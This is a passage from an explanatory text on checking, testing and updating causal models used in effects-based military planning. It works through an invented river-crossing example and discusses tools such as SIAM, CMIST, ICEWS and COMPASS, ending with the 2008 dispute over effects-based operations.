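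If no limit rules out either option, someone still has to choose between a hungrier town and a more dangerous road. A single score would hide that choice. Suppose the program subtracts the probability of an attack from the final value for the council. The late convoys win by 0.41 to 0.21, and they would win with any weight on attacks, because the score leaves out the five-day dip. If the program uses the lowest value for the council instead, the late convoys still win, by 0.13 to 0.02. But if it also gives attacks only a quarter of the weight, the early convoys win by 0.25 to 0.21. The forecasts are identical in all three cases, so a commander who disagrees with the recommendation needs to see the weights as well as the model.

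## Inspecting and altering the model

A commander who disagrees with a recommendation may object to the forecasts as well as the weights. Checking a forecast goes faster in a fixed order, because adjusting the strength of a link is wasted effort if the link shouldn't be there. A sensible order is:

1. Read each link as a sentence, and ask whether it is true and runs in the right direction.
2. Trace the forecast back to the causes that contribute most to it.
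3. Vary the numbers that the experts were least sure of.
4. Look for causes and side effects that nobody entered.
5. Change the model where there is a reason to.
6. Rerun every plan, including the ones nobody questioned.
7. Record what changed and why.

*Assessing the Validity of Uncertain Models* (Bigelow and Davis, 2003) recommended that analysts explain a model to subject experts as a story about the real world. For example, an analyst might say, "Closing the crossing makes food expensive, and expensive food makes the council less willing to drop the rebels." Someone who knows the town can dispute either half. In a model with a thousand links, a checker may have to trace the forecast first and then read only the links that matter to it.

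### Finding the causes that matter in SIAM

SIAM has three functions that help with these checks, and Rosen and Smith demonstrated them on their net of the 1990 Kuwait crisis.

"Driving Parents" ranks the immediate causes of a statement. If an analyst selects "Saddam decides to withdraw from Kuwait peacefully", the program combines the strength of each cause's link to that statement with the cause's current likelihood, and shows the result as a percentage of the total influence. The analyst can then repeat this for the largest cause, working back to the events that start the chain.

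The ranking applies only to the current settings. In the river example, one way to measure a cause's contribution is to rule it out and see how far the council's probability moves. With the crossing closed and no food aid, ruling out a price rise moves the probability by 0.22, and ruling out a fall in rebel supplies moves it by 0.17, so food prices have 56 percent of the influence. Once food aid is added, their share drops to 23 percent. These percentages also don't show how large the total influence is, so a cause with an 80 percent share may still have hardly any effect.

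"Pressure Points" looks for starting events that could change the forecast. For each starting event, the program varies the event from certainly false to certainly true, follows every path from it to the chosen statement, and records how much that statement's probability changes. It then ranks the events.

It also divides each movement into two parts. In an invented example, the probability of a peaceful withdrawal is 0.40 now, but would be 0.35 if King Fahd certainly refused to admit foreign troops and 0.60 if he certainly agreed. His decision could therefore raise the forecast by 0.20, its promoting potential, or lower it by 0.05, its inhibiting potential. If he had almost agreed already and the forecast were 0.58, the promoting potential would be only 0.02 and the inhibiting potential 0.23, so the planner's task would be to keep him from changing his mind.

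To prevent an effect, the planner looks for events with a high inhibiting potential. Rosen and Smith illustrate this by adding a second conclusion to the net, "Saddam decides to invade Saudi Arabia". They also suggested giving the ranking to intelligence staff, since it shows where a gap in knowledge could damage the forecast most. *The Centre of Gravity Network Effects Tool*, by Falzon and Priest, describes an Australian tool that uses Bayesian networks for a similar purpose, to find the vulnerabilities that matter most to an opponent's main source of strength.

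An important event can still rank low. Rosen and Smith noted that an event scores low when some of its paths cancel out others. In the river example, the closure scores only 0.04 for this reason, and food aid scores 0.02 while the crossing is open, so the ranking would not show the value of combining them.

### Varying one doubtful number

The experts in the river example gave the link from the closure to food prices a strength of 0.5. They might have found it hard to say why it wasn't 0.2 or 0.8. Here is the forecast that the council drops the rebels for each value:

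| Strength of the link from closure to prices | Closure only | Closure and food aid |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| 0.8 | 0.27 | 0.33 |

Doing nothing gives 0.32 in every row, and food aid alone gives 0.35, because this link has no influence while the crossing is open.

Above a strength of about 0.63, closing the crossing without sending food is worse than doing nothing. Above about 0.77, the best plan is to send the food and leave the crossing alone. So the advice depends on one judgement, and it changes at a value well within the range over which experts might disagree.

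How much a forecast changes matters less than whether the change affects the choice of plan. If the strength of food aid rises from 0.25 to 0.75 and everything else stays the same, the forecast for the combined plan rises from 0.41 to 0.54. That is a considerable change, but the combined plan remains the best of the four across that range, so a planner choosing among them doesn't need to know exactly where in the range the strength lies. The staff's time is better spent finding out how much grain the town has.

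### Fixing a value by hand

SIAM's third function, the override, lets an analyst replace a statement's computed probability with their own. The program then draws a yellow border around the statement and greys out every event that could affect the final conclusion only through it, because those events no longer have any influence. If an analyst in the Kuwait example set Saddam Hussein's belief in American resolve to true, King Fahd's decision would turn grey unless it had another path to the withdrawal.

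Suppose an analyst working on the river crossing is sure the closure will succeed and thinks 0.36 is too low, so the analyst fixes "Town food prices rise" as false. The forecast for the closure jumps to 0.58, and adding food aid doesn't change it. The convoys appear useless because they help by keeping prices down, and the analyst has already assumed that prices won't rise. The override has turned the net back into the smaller one, which left out food prices.

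The grey shading is only a partial warning. Food aid turns grey because its only path to the council runs through prices. The closure still has a path through the rebels' supplies, so it keeps its normal colour, and nothing on it shows that its harmful path has gone.

Rosen and Smith gave two explanations for a forecast that conflicts with an expert's intuition. The model may lack a cause that the expert has in mind, or the expert may be unable to keep track of the many conflicting influences, in which case the program's answer may be the better one. An override produces the number the expert expected in both cases, without showing which explanation is right. Rosen and Smith expected the analyst to remove the override after finding the source of the disagreement.

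One way to tell a correction from wishful thinking is to ask for a reason that doesn't mention the forecast, such as "The town has sixty days of grain," which someone can check. "The closure ought to do better than 0.36" is only the analyst's expectation. The grain supply justifies a weaker link from the closure to prices, but not the override, because prices can still rise in a well-stocked town. With a link strength of 0.2, the forecast is 0.45, well below 0.58.

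An override is also a poor way to enter news. Suppose the air strike had a 50 percent chance of closing the crossing, and nobody can see whether it worked. Then a report arrives that food prices haven't risen. If the analyst fixes the price rise as false, the chance that the crossing is closed stays at 50 percent, and the council's probability is 0.48. But steady prices are some evidence that the strike failed. If the analyst instead enters the report as evidence, software for Bayesian networks lowers the chance that the crossing is closed to one in three. The rebels' supplies are then less likely to have fallen, and the council's probability is 0.44.

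Overrides are more useful for testing how much an intermediate effect would matter. Rosen and Smith recommended this use, in which the planner fixes a statement at a desired value to see whether achieving that value would influence the outcome enough. On this reading, 0.58 is the most that the closure could achieve if some measure were certain to keep food prices down. A planner can compare that figure with the 0.51 expected from the convoys before committing to anything more elaborate.

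### Changing several assumptions together

Varying one number at a time assumes that the others are right. Davis, in *Exploratory Analysis*, objected that analysts usually test a few variables "while pretending that other highly uncertain variables are known", and called this seriously misleading. He proposed running the model with many combinations of the uncertain assumptions to see under which combinations a plan succeeds.

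In an example from Davis's monograph on effects-based operations, an army with 7,000 armoured vehicles invades a neighbour at 70 kilometres a day and stops when it has lost half its vehicles. The defender spends two days suppressing air defences, then 300 aircraft fly two sorties a day each and destroy two vehicles per sortie, or 1,200 vehicles a day. The invader therefore keeps moving for almost five days and covers about 340 kilometres. Kuwait City is less than 100 kilometres from the Iraqi border, so on these assumptions air power can't save the city.

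Davis imagined a commander who questions the assumptions. Would poorly motivated troops really go on until half their vehicles were gone? Could early strikes on bridges and other choke points hold them up for two days? The same arithmetic gives these distances for the four combinations:

| The invader stops after losing | No initial delay | Two-day delay |
|---|---|---|
| Half its vehicles | 340 km | 200 km |
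| A quarter of its vehicles | 240 km | 100 km |

Only the two changes together bring the halt anywhere near 100 kilometres. An analyst who tested them separately would have reported that an early halt could not be achieved.

Some evidence supports the lower figure. Davis cited a historical study in which attackers in the Arab-Israeli wars gave up after casualties of 2 to 7 percent. Armoured vehicles were lost at about five times that rate, which suggests a range of 10 to 35 percent, below the customary 50 percent. However, losses were seldom the reason for stopping. More often, an army withdrew because the enemy had outmanoeuvred it. It is therefore reasonable to try the lower figure, but the evidence is not strong enough to rely on it.

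The same method can show where a plan breaks down. In the river example, smugglers might keep the rebels supplied, so the link from the closure to rebel supplies could be weaker than 0.75. This grid gives the forecast for closing the crossing and sending food aid:

| Strength of closure on rebel supplies | Closure on prices 0.2 | Closure on prices 0.5 | Closure on prices 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
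| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.26 |

If only the supply link is much weaker than the experts expected, the plan still gives 0.39. If only the price link is much stronger, it gives 0.33, just above the 0.32 for doing nothing. If the experts were wrong about both links, it gives 0.26, which is worse than doing nothing.

Davis suggested summarising such results for a decision-maker as a most likely, a best and a worst outcome for each plan, where best and worst mean roughly the limits of what the analyst considers 90 percent likely. Simply taking the extremes of the grid gives:

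| Plan | Most likely | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Food aid only | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Closure only | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Closure and food aid | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.26 |

The combined plan could fall short of expectations by much more than it could exceed them, which isn't clear from the single figure of 0.51. The first two rows look certain only because the grid varies nothing but the closure's effects.

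Davis wanted planners to use the bad cases to find hedges. Here the combined plan does worse than food aid alone only when prices react strongly. A larger food shipment (strength 0.75 instead of 0.5) would raise the worst case from 0.26 to 0.34. The planner could also count the town's grain before closing anything.

If each uncertain input can take three values, two inputs give nine cases and ten give 59,049. Davis pointed to methods from industrial statistics for choosing a much smaller set of runs, spread out so that the analyst can still see which variables and combinations matter. He also wanted simple models for exploration because there are so many cases, and *Broad and Selectively Deep* (2023) makes a similar recommendation.

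### When the structure is wrong

All of these runs use the same diagram. In *Paradigm-Level Issues in M&S*, Davis (2010) distinguished uncertainty about a model's inputs from uncertainty about how to build the model, and judged the second kind worse.

In the river example, two experts who disagree about whom hungry residents would blame put the forecast for the closure alone at 0.49 and 0.26. Changing the two strengths in the grid moves that forecast only between 0.21 and 0.45, so no cell matches the first expert's forecast of 0.49.

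A missing cause is even more dangerous. If the staff used the smaller net without food prices and varied the strength of its supply link, the closure would give 0.58, 0.51 or 0.44, against 0.37 for doing nothing. Because the closure would do better in every case, the staff would probably call it robust. Exploratory analysis varies only what someone thought to include, and a large number of runs can make people forget this.

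Even the sign of a link can depend on how researchers set up the question. *Estimating the extent and sources of model uncertainty in political science* reports more than 3.6 billion estimates on four topics, including democratization and trust in institutions. Most explanatory factors had a significant positive effect in a substantial share of the models and a significant negative effect in others. These were statistical models fitted to data, so the result doesn't carry over directly to experts' judgements, but it is still a good reason to rerun a net with a doubtful promoting link changed to an inhibiting one.

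When experts disagree about the underlying model, one response is to build several. Auping, Kwakkel and Thissen, in *Better Robustly Right than Accurately Wrong*, recommended simulating the alternatives together instead of waiting for agreement. For the river crossing, that could mean building one net for each of the two experts' views. A plan that does well in both nets is safer than one that works only if a particular expert is right.

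During the Kuwait crisis, Davis and a colleague built alternative models of how Saddam Hussein reasoned, at a time when American intelligence was so confident in its picture of him that it discounted an invasion. According to Davis, one of the models correctly predicted both the invasion and Saddam's later behaviour. That is less impressive than if they had built only one model, because the more models someone builds, the more likely one is to fit. But the purpose was to make planners hedge, and a model that included an invasion would have given them a reason to do so.

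Davis also used people and computers to look for possibilities nobody had listed. He recommended human war games because players are good at inventing tactics and finding ways to cheat. In one study, his team used ideas from a brainstorming session to build a simulation in which some actions occasionally had the opposite of the expected effect. Creative analysts had already foreseen most of the results, but a few valuable possibilities were new. In another study, on options for long-range strikes, the team had a program generate combinations and discovered "to our chagrin" that they had missed some important ones. Such programs only recombine parts that people supply, so they could pair the closure with food aid but couldn't add the price of food as a factor if nobody had included it.

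### Debugging a PMESII model

When a PMESII model combines several models, someone checking a strange result may first need to find which one produced it. *An Integrated Development Environment for PMESII Model Authoring, Integration, Validation and Debugging* (Pioch, Melhuish and colleagues, 2007) describes CMIST, a toolkit for this that BAE Systems developed for the US Air Force. CMIST joins cause-and-effect nets, system dynamics models and agent-based models, and its checking tools are adapted from the debuggers that programmers use.

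An analyst can run the simulation, pause it, move it forward one step at a time, and watch chosen variables change. The analyst can also set breakpoints to stop the run at chosen places. Charts show how each variable changes over time. On a map, rings around the actors grow or shrink with some property, such as a group's strength.

One of their illustrations shows what an analyst might find this way. A terrorist group's status becomes "degraded" if it has less than $1 million in funding and fewer than 100 members. Otherwise the group is active. Under this rule, a group with $5 million and no members remains active. The final forecast would show this only as attacks that continue for no obvious reason. An analyst who watched membership, funding and status together would see that the group was still active after its membership reached zero.

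The conversions between models also need checking. In the same illustration, a cause-and-effect net gives the probability that the American public supports the war, and the toolkit multiplies it by $100 million to get a monthly amount of aid for the economic model, so a probability of 0.5 becomes $50 million a month. If the real choice is between full aid and none, the economic model uses an amount that would never be paid.

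Pioch and colleagues also compared three runs of a small demonstration model: one with no intervention, one with an attack by the friendly side, and one with that attack and the enemy's counterattack. Adding one event at a time makes it easier to see where the runs' curves separate. If the simulation uses random numbers, the analyst should use the same ones in each run, because otherwise some of the difference may be due to chance.

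A debugger can show that a rule took effect in week 12 and which values triggered it, but someone who knows the real groups still has to read the rule and judge whether they behave that way.

### Keeping a record of changes

The notes stored in SIAM explain the current values, but a reader also needs to know what the values used to be. A useful entry in a change log for the river crossing might look like this:

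| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date and person | 4 March, economic analyst |
| Change | Strength of the link from closure to food prices reduced from 0.5 to 0.2 |
| Reason | The town has about sixty days of grain |
| Source | Interview with one merchant on 3 March, not yet confirmed |
| Forecast for closure only | 0.36 before, 0.45 after |
| Forecast for closure and food aid | 0.51 before, 0.53 after |
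| When to reconsider | If a second source puts the stocks below twenty days |

The log entry should include the forecasts because changing one link can affect a decision that nobody was discussing. Here the benefit of adding food aid to the closure drops from 0.15 to 0.09, which might persuade a commander to cancel a dangerous convoy based on one merchant's account. The log should also list every override still in force, who set it, and a date for removing it.

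Analysts should write down the reason for a change before they rerun the model. Otherwise they can easily try several values, keep the one whose forecast they like best, and justify it afterwards. For the same reason, the log should include changes they tried and rejected. If eleven of the last twelve accepted changes improved the forecast for the commander's favourite plan, a colleague who had no part in making them should review the reasons.

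## Testing the model, and the limits of poorly understood causes

A change log shows how a model reached its present form, but somebody still has to find out whether its forecasts deserve belief. People who say they have validated a model may have done any of four things:

1. Checked that the software computes what its rules specify.
2. Asked experts who didn't build the model whether they accept its causes and links.
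3. Tried the model on past cases that its builders didn't use.
4. Compared its forecasts with what happened afterwards.

A model can forecast badly even if its software has no errors and a review panel has approved it. When a model is described as "validated", it is worth asking whether its owners tested the software, had a panel review the model, or compared its forecasts with actual outcomes.

### What the easier tests can show

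Checking the software is the easiest test because a right answer exists. An analyst can work through a small net by hand, as with the river crossing, and compare the result with the program's output. Setting every causal strength to zero should return every statement to its baseline. These checks don't show whether the model is right about how rebels or town councils behave.

A panel's approval is weaker evidence for a model if its members learned the subject from the same books and reports as the model's builders. People also readily approve a diagram that looks plausible. A staff could test how closely the panel is checking by secretly reversing two or three links in the copy it hands out. If the panel doesn't notice, its approval is little evidence that the other links are right.

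Past cases are a better test, but builders find it hard to keep them separate from the model. Experts who draw a net of the 1990 Kuwait crisis already know how it ended. Even when researchers set some cases aside for testing, they can end up fitting the model to those cases after enough rounds of testing and adjustment, as Ward, Metternich and colleagues (2013) explain in *Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future*. They therefore put more trust in data that didn't exist when researchers built the model.

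How strictly a model should be tested depends on its use. The National Academies chapter *Military Missions and How IOS Models Can Help*, from a 2008 review of behavioural modelling, lists three military uses: planning, training, and the design and purchase of equipment. An instructor can train officers with a simulated crowd that reacts plausibly, even if real crowds react that way half as often as the simulated one. A planner deciding whether to close a crossing needs the frequencies to be roughly right. The chapter also warns that a model of a small street battle doesn't indicate how the whole campaign will turn out, so a good test result at one scale doesn't show that a model works at another. It argues strongly that commanders need models of societies, but that doesn't mean anyone can build reliable ones.

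### Why few forecasts can be checked against events

A single crisis can't show whether the model was right to give the closure with food aid a probability of 0.51, against 0.32 for doing nothing. Researchers would need about 100 comparable crises in which someone carried out the plan, and another 100 in which nobody acted, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that large with a standard statistical test. They would need about 2,200 of each to test the closure alone, which raises the probability only to 0.36. Nobody has that many comparable crises, and a wider search brings in crises that are less alike.

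The staff also carries out only one plan, so nobody sees what the council would have done under the others, even though the model's advice depends on the difference between plans. And since the staff picks the plan with the best forecast, it tends to pick one whose forecast is too high. If ten plans are equally good and their forecasts contain random errors, the top-ranked plan probably has an error in its favor. Results will then fall short of the forecast on average, even if the model has no general bias towards optimism.

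Rebels who expect the closure will stockpile ammunition, so the causal strength that experts estimated from earlier closures no longer applies. A commander's reaction to a forecast can also make the model look less accurate than it is. If the model forecasts a rise in food prices, the commander may send food and prevent it. Scoring that forecast as a false alarm penalises the model for a useful warning.

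A staff can get more evidence from one crisis by also scoring forecasts of the intermediate effects. Ward and colleagues use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between each forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose a model gave a probability of 0.8 to a fall in rebel supplies and 0.6 to a rise in food prices, and both happened. The score is (0.2² + 0.4²)/2 = 0.10. Lower is better, and someone who answered 0.5 every time would score 0.25. Two forecasts are too few to judge a model by, but a campaign might supply dozens. Most of them would concern effects close to the action, and a good score on food prices is only weak evidence that the model can forecast the council's decision.

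### How doubt grows along a chain

Suppose each effect in a chain is more probable by 0.5 when its cause is certain than when its cause is ruled out. If no other cause of these effects changes, the differences multiply along the chain. The action then raises the probability of the direct effect by 0.5, the second-order effect by 0.25 and the third-order effect by 0.125.

Now suppose the experts know only that each link's shift lies somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7:

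| Effect | Shift if every link is 0.5 | Lowest shift | Highest shift | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| Second-order | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 5.4 |
| Third-order | 0.125 | 0.027 | 0.343 | 12.7 |

The gap between the lowest and highest shift is slightly narrower for the third-order effect (0.32) than for the direct one (0.40), but it is larger relative to the size of the effect. This matters to a planner deciding whether the action is worthwhile, because a gain of 0.343 might justify an air strike, while a gain of 0.027 almost certainly wouldn't.

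The extremes occur only if the estimates for all three links are wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent and spread evenly over the range, the third-order shift lies between about 0.07 and 0.18 in roughly seven cases out of ten. But one group of experts usually judges the whole chain, and if they overestimate the effect of bombing on supplies, they may well overestimate the effect of shortages on morale too.

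Errors about the direction of an effect also accumulate. If each link has an independent 10 percent chance of working in the opposite direction from the one drawn, the third-order effect has a 24 percent chance of going the opposite way from the forecast. The 1991 attacks on Iraq's electricity supply, which Saddam Hussein turned to his advantage, may be an example.

The number of steps in a forecast is only a rough guide to how far to trust it. If engineers know that each link between a substation and a water tap has a shift between 0.85 and 0.95, three such links together have a shift between 0.61 and 0.86, a ratio of only 1.4 to 1. A single link to a leader's decision is more uncertain than that in the table. Jobbágy (2009) argues in a Leiden doctoral thesis, *From Effects-Based Operations to Effects-Based Force*, that cause and effect in war are easy to investigate only when they are closely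 linked, because other factors enter as the distance grows. The arithmetic supports this argument if "closely linked" means well understood and not just one step away.

### Crisis forecasts that people have scored

Researchers have more thoroughly scored forecasts from related programs that warn of political crises but do not estimate how military action would affect them. DARPA started one such program, the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS), in 2007. According to slides from Parus Analytics, it had $40 million in funding for 2007 to 2011 and aimed to forecast instability in Asia 6 to 24 months ahead with 70 to 80 percent accuracy. Software turned 8.5 million news stories into records of who did what to whom, and statistical models made forecasts from those records.

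The developers scored ICEWS on "events of interest", such as a rebellion or a domestic political crisis. *ICEWS Events of Interest Ground Truth Data Set*, by Lustick, O'Brien and colleagues, records whether each type of event occurred in each country in each month, so a scorer can mark every forecast right or wrong.

*Prediction of Intrastate Conflict Using State Structural Factors and Events Data* (Tikuisis, Carment and Samy, 2012) summarises the published results for ICEWS. ICEWS was usually more than 90 percent accurate, but it correctly predicted fewer than 56 percent of the beginnings and endings of events, even when a forecast only had to get the year right. Its forecasts of domestic political crises were disappointingly poor.

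The 90 percent is less impressive than it sounds because crises are rare. In the 25 countries that Tikuisis and colleagues studied for a model of their own, crises occurred in about 6 percent of half-month periods. Here are two imaginary forecasters who each judge 1,000 such periods, 60 of which contain a crisis:

| | Never warns | Warns 80 times, 40 of them correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (all correct calls) | 94% | 94% |
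| Recall (share of crises found) | 0% | 67% |
| Precision (share of warnings that were right) | None given | 50% |

If crises were about as rare in the ICEWS countries, a program that never predicted a crisis would have beaten the 70 to 80 percent target. Tikuisis and colleagues found that their own model was usually more than 90 percent accurate, but they judged its precision and recall too low and too erratic for practical use.

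Ward and colleagues, some of whom also worked on ICEWS, tested a related research model of civil war. They fitted it to data from 2001 to 2010 and tried it on 2011. When they counted any probability above 0.5 as a warning, the model correctly flagged 199 of the 286 months in which a country was at war, with 33 false alarms.

Most of those months were in wars already under way. The model did much worse on the five new wars. In the month each one began, its probabilities were 0.271 for Côte d'Ivoire, 0.260 for Senegal, 0.115 for Nigeria, 0.005 for Syria and 0.004 for Libya. The probabilities for Syria and Libya were no higher a month later. Ward and colleagues acknowledged that these results made the model look weaker than its overall statistics did.

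A rule predicting that every war will continue next month would have missed only the first month of each new war, or about 5 of the 286. It would need prompt reports of where wars were happening, and it would give a false alarm whenever one ended. It also could not warn of new wars, which is what policymakers most want. Still, it shows how a forecaster can score well by predicting that current conditions will continue.

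*Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025) forecasts conflict deaths for small squares on a map and compares its models with five simple benchmarks. One predicts no deaths anywhere, another stays close to the last count, and the other three use past death counts as the forecast. A causal model of the town council should be tested against a similar benchmark, such as the assumption that the council will do next month what it did this month.

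The same paper uses a score that can test even tools that give a range of likely outcomes instead of one answer. The model produces 1,000 possible death counts for a square, and the scorer sorts them into 11 bins, from zero to more than 1,000 deaths. Lower scores are better. The score is about 1 if 500 of the 1,000 fall in the bin that contains the actual death count, and almost 10 if none do.

Single successes and failures are much weaker evidence of a model's accuracy. Predictive Heuristics' *Prediction versus Explanation?* (2013) notes that WIRED criticised ICEWS for missing the Arab Spring, although the project covered only Asia at the time. AFCEA's *Data Analytics Programs Help Predict Global Unrest* opens with analysts forecasting a possible political crisis in Paraguay three months before parliament removed the president in June 2012. To judge that success, a reader would need to know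 how often analysts gave similar warnings about countries that stayed calm.

Scoring also takes a lot of work. EMBERS, a system that forecasts civil unrest, ran around the clock for four years and covered ten countries. Its developers call it reliable in *EMBERS at 4 years* (2016), but they report that having people compile the record of actual events was the most labour-intensive part of the project. A military staff that wants a track record for its forecasts will have to assign someone to do this.

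Ward and colleagues also warn that a model can contain real causes and still be a poor guide to when and where something will happen. They replicated the model from a famous statistical study of civil war by James Fearon and David Laitin for 1999 and projected it over the next ten years. This was a harsh test, because Fearon and Laitin had set out to explain wars, not forecast them, and the projection used conditions from 1999 throughout. Many of the study's causes were statistically significant, but with a threshold of 0.5, the model predicted 2 of the 33 wars that broke out and gave no false alarms. With a threshold of 0.05, it predicted 21 and gave 508 false alarms.

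None of these systems forecast the effect of an action. A program might correctly predict fighting in a town next month without helping the staff decide whether to close the crossing. The staff needs to know how closing it would change the fighting, and the scores above don't measure how well a program predicts that.

### A test in an invented city

Because real cases are scarce, testers can build a simulated world in which they know the truth. For DARPA's COMPASS programme, Sandia built COMPASSville, a simulated city of about 480,000 people. *The Grey Zone Test Range Integrated Urban Simulation Environment* (Kelic, Beyeler and colleagues, 2020) describes the city, which has networks for power, food, fuel and transport, and residents whose mood changes when a service fails or the government changes its policy. The adversaries follow scripts for a simulated year, so the testers know their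 real goals and strategies.

Software from four teams monitored prices, power cuts, news reports and social media, and estimated what each adversary was trying to achieve. The teams could also gather more information with probes, such as watching a petrol station or surveying a district's residents.

At the end of the year, three of the four teams met the programme's criteria for accuracy and precision, and for recall on at least one kind of hypothesis. The fourth missed some criteria, although it had produced high-scoring hypotheses early on.

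Other results were less encouraging about learning to understand an adversary by acting and watching what follows. The probes showed no tendency to improve the hypotheses. Watching the city for a year improved recall for some of the programs but otherwise made no measurable difference. Kelic and colleagues noted that the teams had very little time to learn how to use the probes, so this wasn't a fair test of probing in general. They suggested that observation may have helped so little because the programs gave too much weight to background information about each adversary's habits, or because the simulation didn't supply enough evidence to identify the right answer.

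If the programs gave the background information too much weight, their good final scores may be due more to that information than to any detection. The testers could check this by scoring a guess based only on the background information, or by giving the programs a misleading profile of one adversary and measuring how quickly they stopped relying on it.

COMPASS tools estimate goals and strategies, so the test doesn't show how well anyone can forecast the effects of an action. A similar test could measure that. One team would write a hidden model of a town and let another team study the town's history. The second team would then build an influence net and forecast the result of an action the town had never experienced. The model could be run twice, once with the action and once without, which is impossible with a real town. But its residents would follow rules that somebody invented, so a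 good forecast would show skill at modelling that kind of world and not necessarily ours.

### Indicators and updating during an operation

A staff can also test a forecast while the operation is going on, provided it decides beforehand what would count as failure. Otherwise a disappointed planner can always claim that the effect is still on its way. For the plan to close the crossing and send food, the list might look like this:

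| Forecast | When to look | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food prices don't rise | Days 3 to 10 | Grain stays within 10 percent of its old price | Grain rises by more than 25 percent |
| Rebel supplies fall | Day 10 | Rebels ration ammunition | Rebels fire as often as before |
| The council drops the rebels | From day 10 | The council stops paying them | The council signs a new agreement with them |

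Each piece of evidence should change the forecast by an amount that depends on how reliable the sign is. The model gives a probability of 0.8 that rebel supplies fall. Suppose observers would notice rationing 70 percent of the time if supplies had fallen, and would wrongly report it 20 percent of the time if they hadn't. If a report of rationing arrives, the probability that supplies have fallen becomes

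0.8 × 0.7 / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.93.

If no report arrives, it falls to 0.6. The forecast probability that the council drops the rebels rises from 0.51 to 0.55 in the first case and falls to 0.45 in the second.

Bad news may also mean that a link is wrong. Suppose the experts thought there was a 20 percent chance that smugglers could keep the rebels supplied, in which case the closure would cut supplies with probability 0.4 instead of 0.8. If the staff learns for certain that supplies haven't fallen, the chance that smugglers are at work rises to

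0.2 × 0.6 / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.43.

One failure is enough reason to look for the smugglers, though it doesn't prove that they exist. The staff should then change the link in the model as well as this forecast, because any later plan to close a different crossing depends on the same judgement.

Kott and Morse recommend building this kind of correction into the planning routine. They borrow a method from control engineering called model predictive control, in which a controller plans far ahead, carries out only the first part of the plan, measures the result and plans again. In their example, an international mission plans 18 months ahead but revises the plan every three months. An error in the model then affects three months of action before someone can correct it.

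The method works well for aircraft because sensors report quickly and disturbances in the air aren't deliberate. Kott and Morse acknowledge that reports from a troubled country are often incomplete or deliberately distorted, and mention how hard it was to learn what sanctions were doing inside Iraq after 1991. Replanning also can't undo everything. If the council signs an agreement with the rebels on day 6, a review in month three is too late to prevent it.

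A 2009 American study followed a similar cycle for a friendly country facing an insurgency, using COMPOEX, Senturion and other tools. Teams playing the intervening nations, their opponents and the population made plans, and the models estimated the effects over ten years. A separate team of experts reviewed the estimates and decided what happened next. Where the experts and the models differed widely, the analysts could adjust the models for the next phase. This may have been sensible for running a game, but it would make any later agreement between the models and the experts weak evidence that either was right.

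### Finding out which cause was responsible

An indicator can change for reasons that have nothing to do with the plan. *Assessing Non-Kinetic Effects in Support of Military Operations* (Chojnacki and Harrell, 2026), a paper on cyber and information operations, takes an example from American doctrine, which suggests counting anti-government rallies to see whether a city's people have come to support their elected leaders. Rallies may become less frequent because people have changed their minds, but also because they fear a police crackdown, the opposition has switched to less visible methods, or it is the wrong season for rallies.

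Chojnacki and Harrell recommend analysis of competing hypotheses, a method that Richards Heuer developed for the CIA. Analysts list the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then mark whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation. They favour the explanation with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most evidence for it. Evidence that fits every explanation can't help them choose, so they set it aside. For the rallies, a count of arrests would be more useful than another count of rallies, because arrests should rise if a crackdown is responsible.

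They try the method on the 2020 war in Nagorno-Karabakh, where Armenian soldiers and civilians fled from Azerbaijani forces. They conclude that information and psychological operations were the main cause of the collapse in Armenian morale, ahead of battlefield losses. But their table marks both the collapse of Armenian defensive lines and the flight of civilians as inconsistent with the explanation that Armenia lost because of its battlefield losses. Heavy losses would cause defensive lines to collapse, and people often flee from an advancing army. The two explanations also overlap, because much of the Azerbaijani messaging consisted of videos of drone strikes destroying Armenian equipment.

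If those two marks are wrong, the table supports its conclusion much less strongly. The method still has merit because a reader can find the doubtful marks in a minute or two. Chojnacki and Harrell also note that they already knew how the war ended, which makes it easier to choose evidence that fits.

Comparing the town with a similar one can separate causes more convincingly than a table of judgements. Suppose grain prices rise by 30 percent in the town after the crossing closes, and by 25 percent in a similar town nearby whose crossing stays open. Most of the rise probably comes from something that affects both towns, such as a poor harvest, and the closure accounts for about 5 percentage points. This assumes that prices in the two towns would otherwise have moved together, and that the closure didn't push up prices in the second town by sending traders there. The staff has to start recording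 prices in both towns before the closure, which is another reason to choose the indicators early.

Timing can also help rule out a cause. If prices began to rise a week before the crossing closed, the closure itself can't have started the rise, though traders may have raised prices because they heard it was coming.

### The dispute over effects-based operations

In 2008 General James Mattis, who led US Joint Forces Command, ordered it to stop using the terms and concepts of effects-based operations. The command shaped how the American services trained and planned together, so his order mattered well beyond his own staff. In *USJFCOM Commander's Guidance for Effects-based Operations*, Mattis argued that it was "not scientifically possible to accurately predict the outcome of an action" because the enemy adapts and any operating environment has an infinite number of variables. He also argued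 that the approach required knowledge of the enemy that nobody could obtain, and that it encouraged headquarters to collect ever more information and control subordinates too closely. He wanted commanders to state their purpose clearly and let subordinates adapt.

Although Mattis rejected parts of effects-based thinking, he accepted that it had helped with "closed systems" such as power grids, road networks and railways, and had made planners examine the possible consequences of their actions. He also kept the practice of regularly assessing whether an operation was making progress.

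In defence of the approach, Armed Forces Journal's *Maligned and misunderstood* argued that Mattis was describing how people misused the idea, not what its originators intended. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Improvisation Won't Do It* reported airmen's view that the approach was no longer just a theory. Some years later, the same magazine's *The Assault on EBO* quoted Major General Thomas Andersen, who ran the Air Force's doctrine centre, as supporting it "as a way of thinking about, planning, and executing operations."

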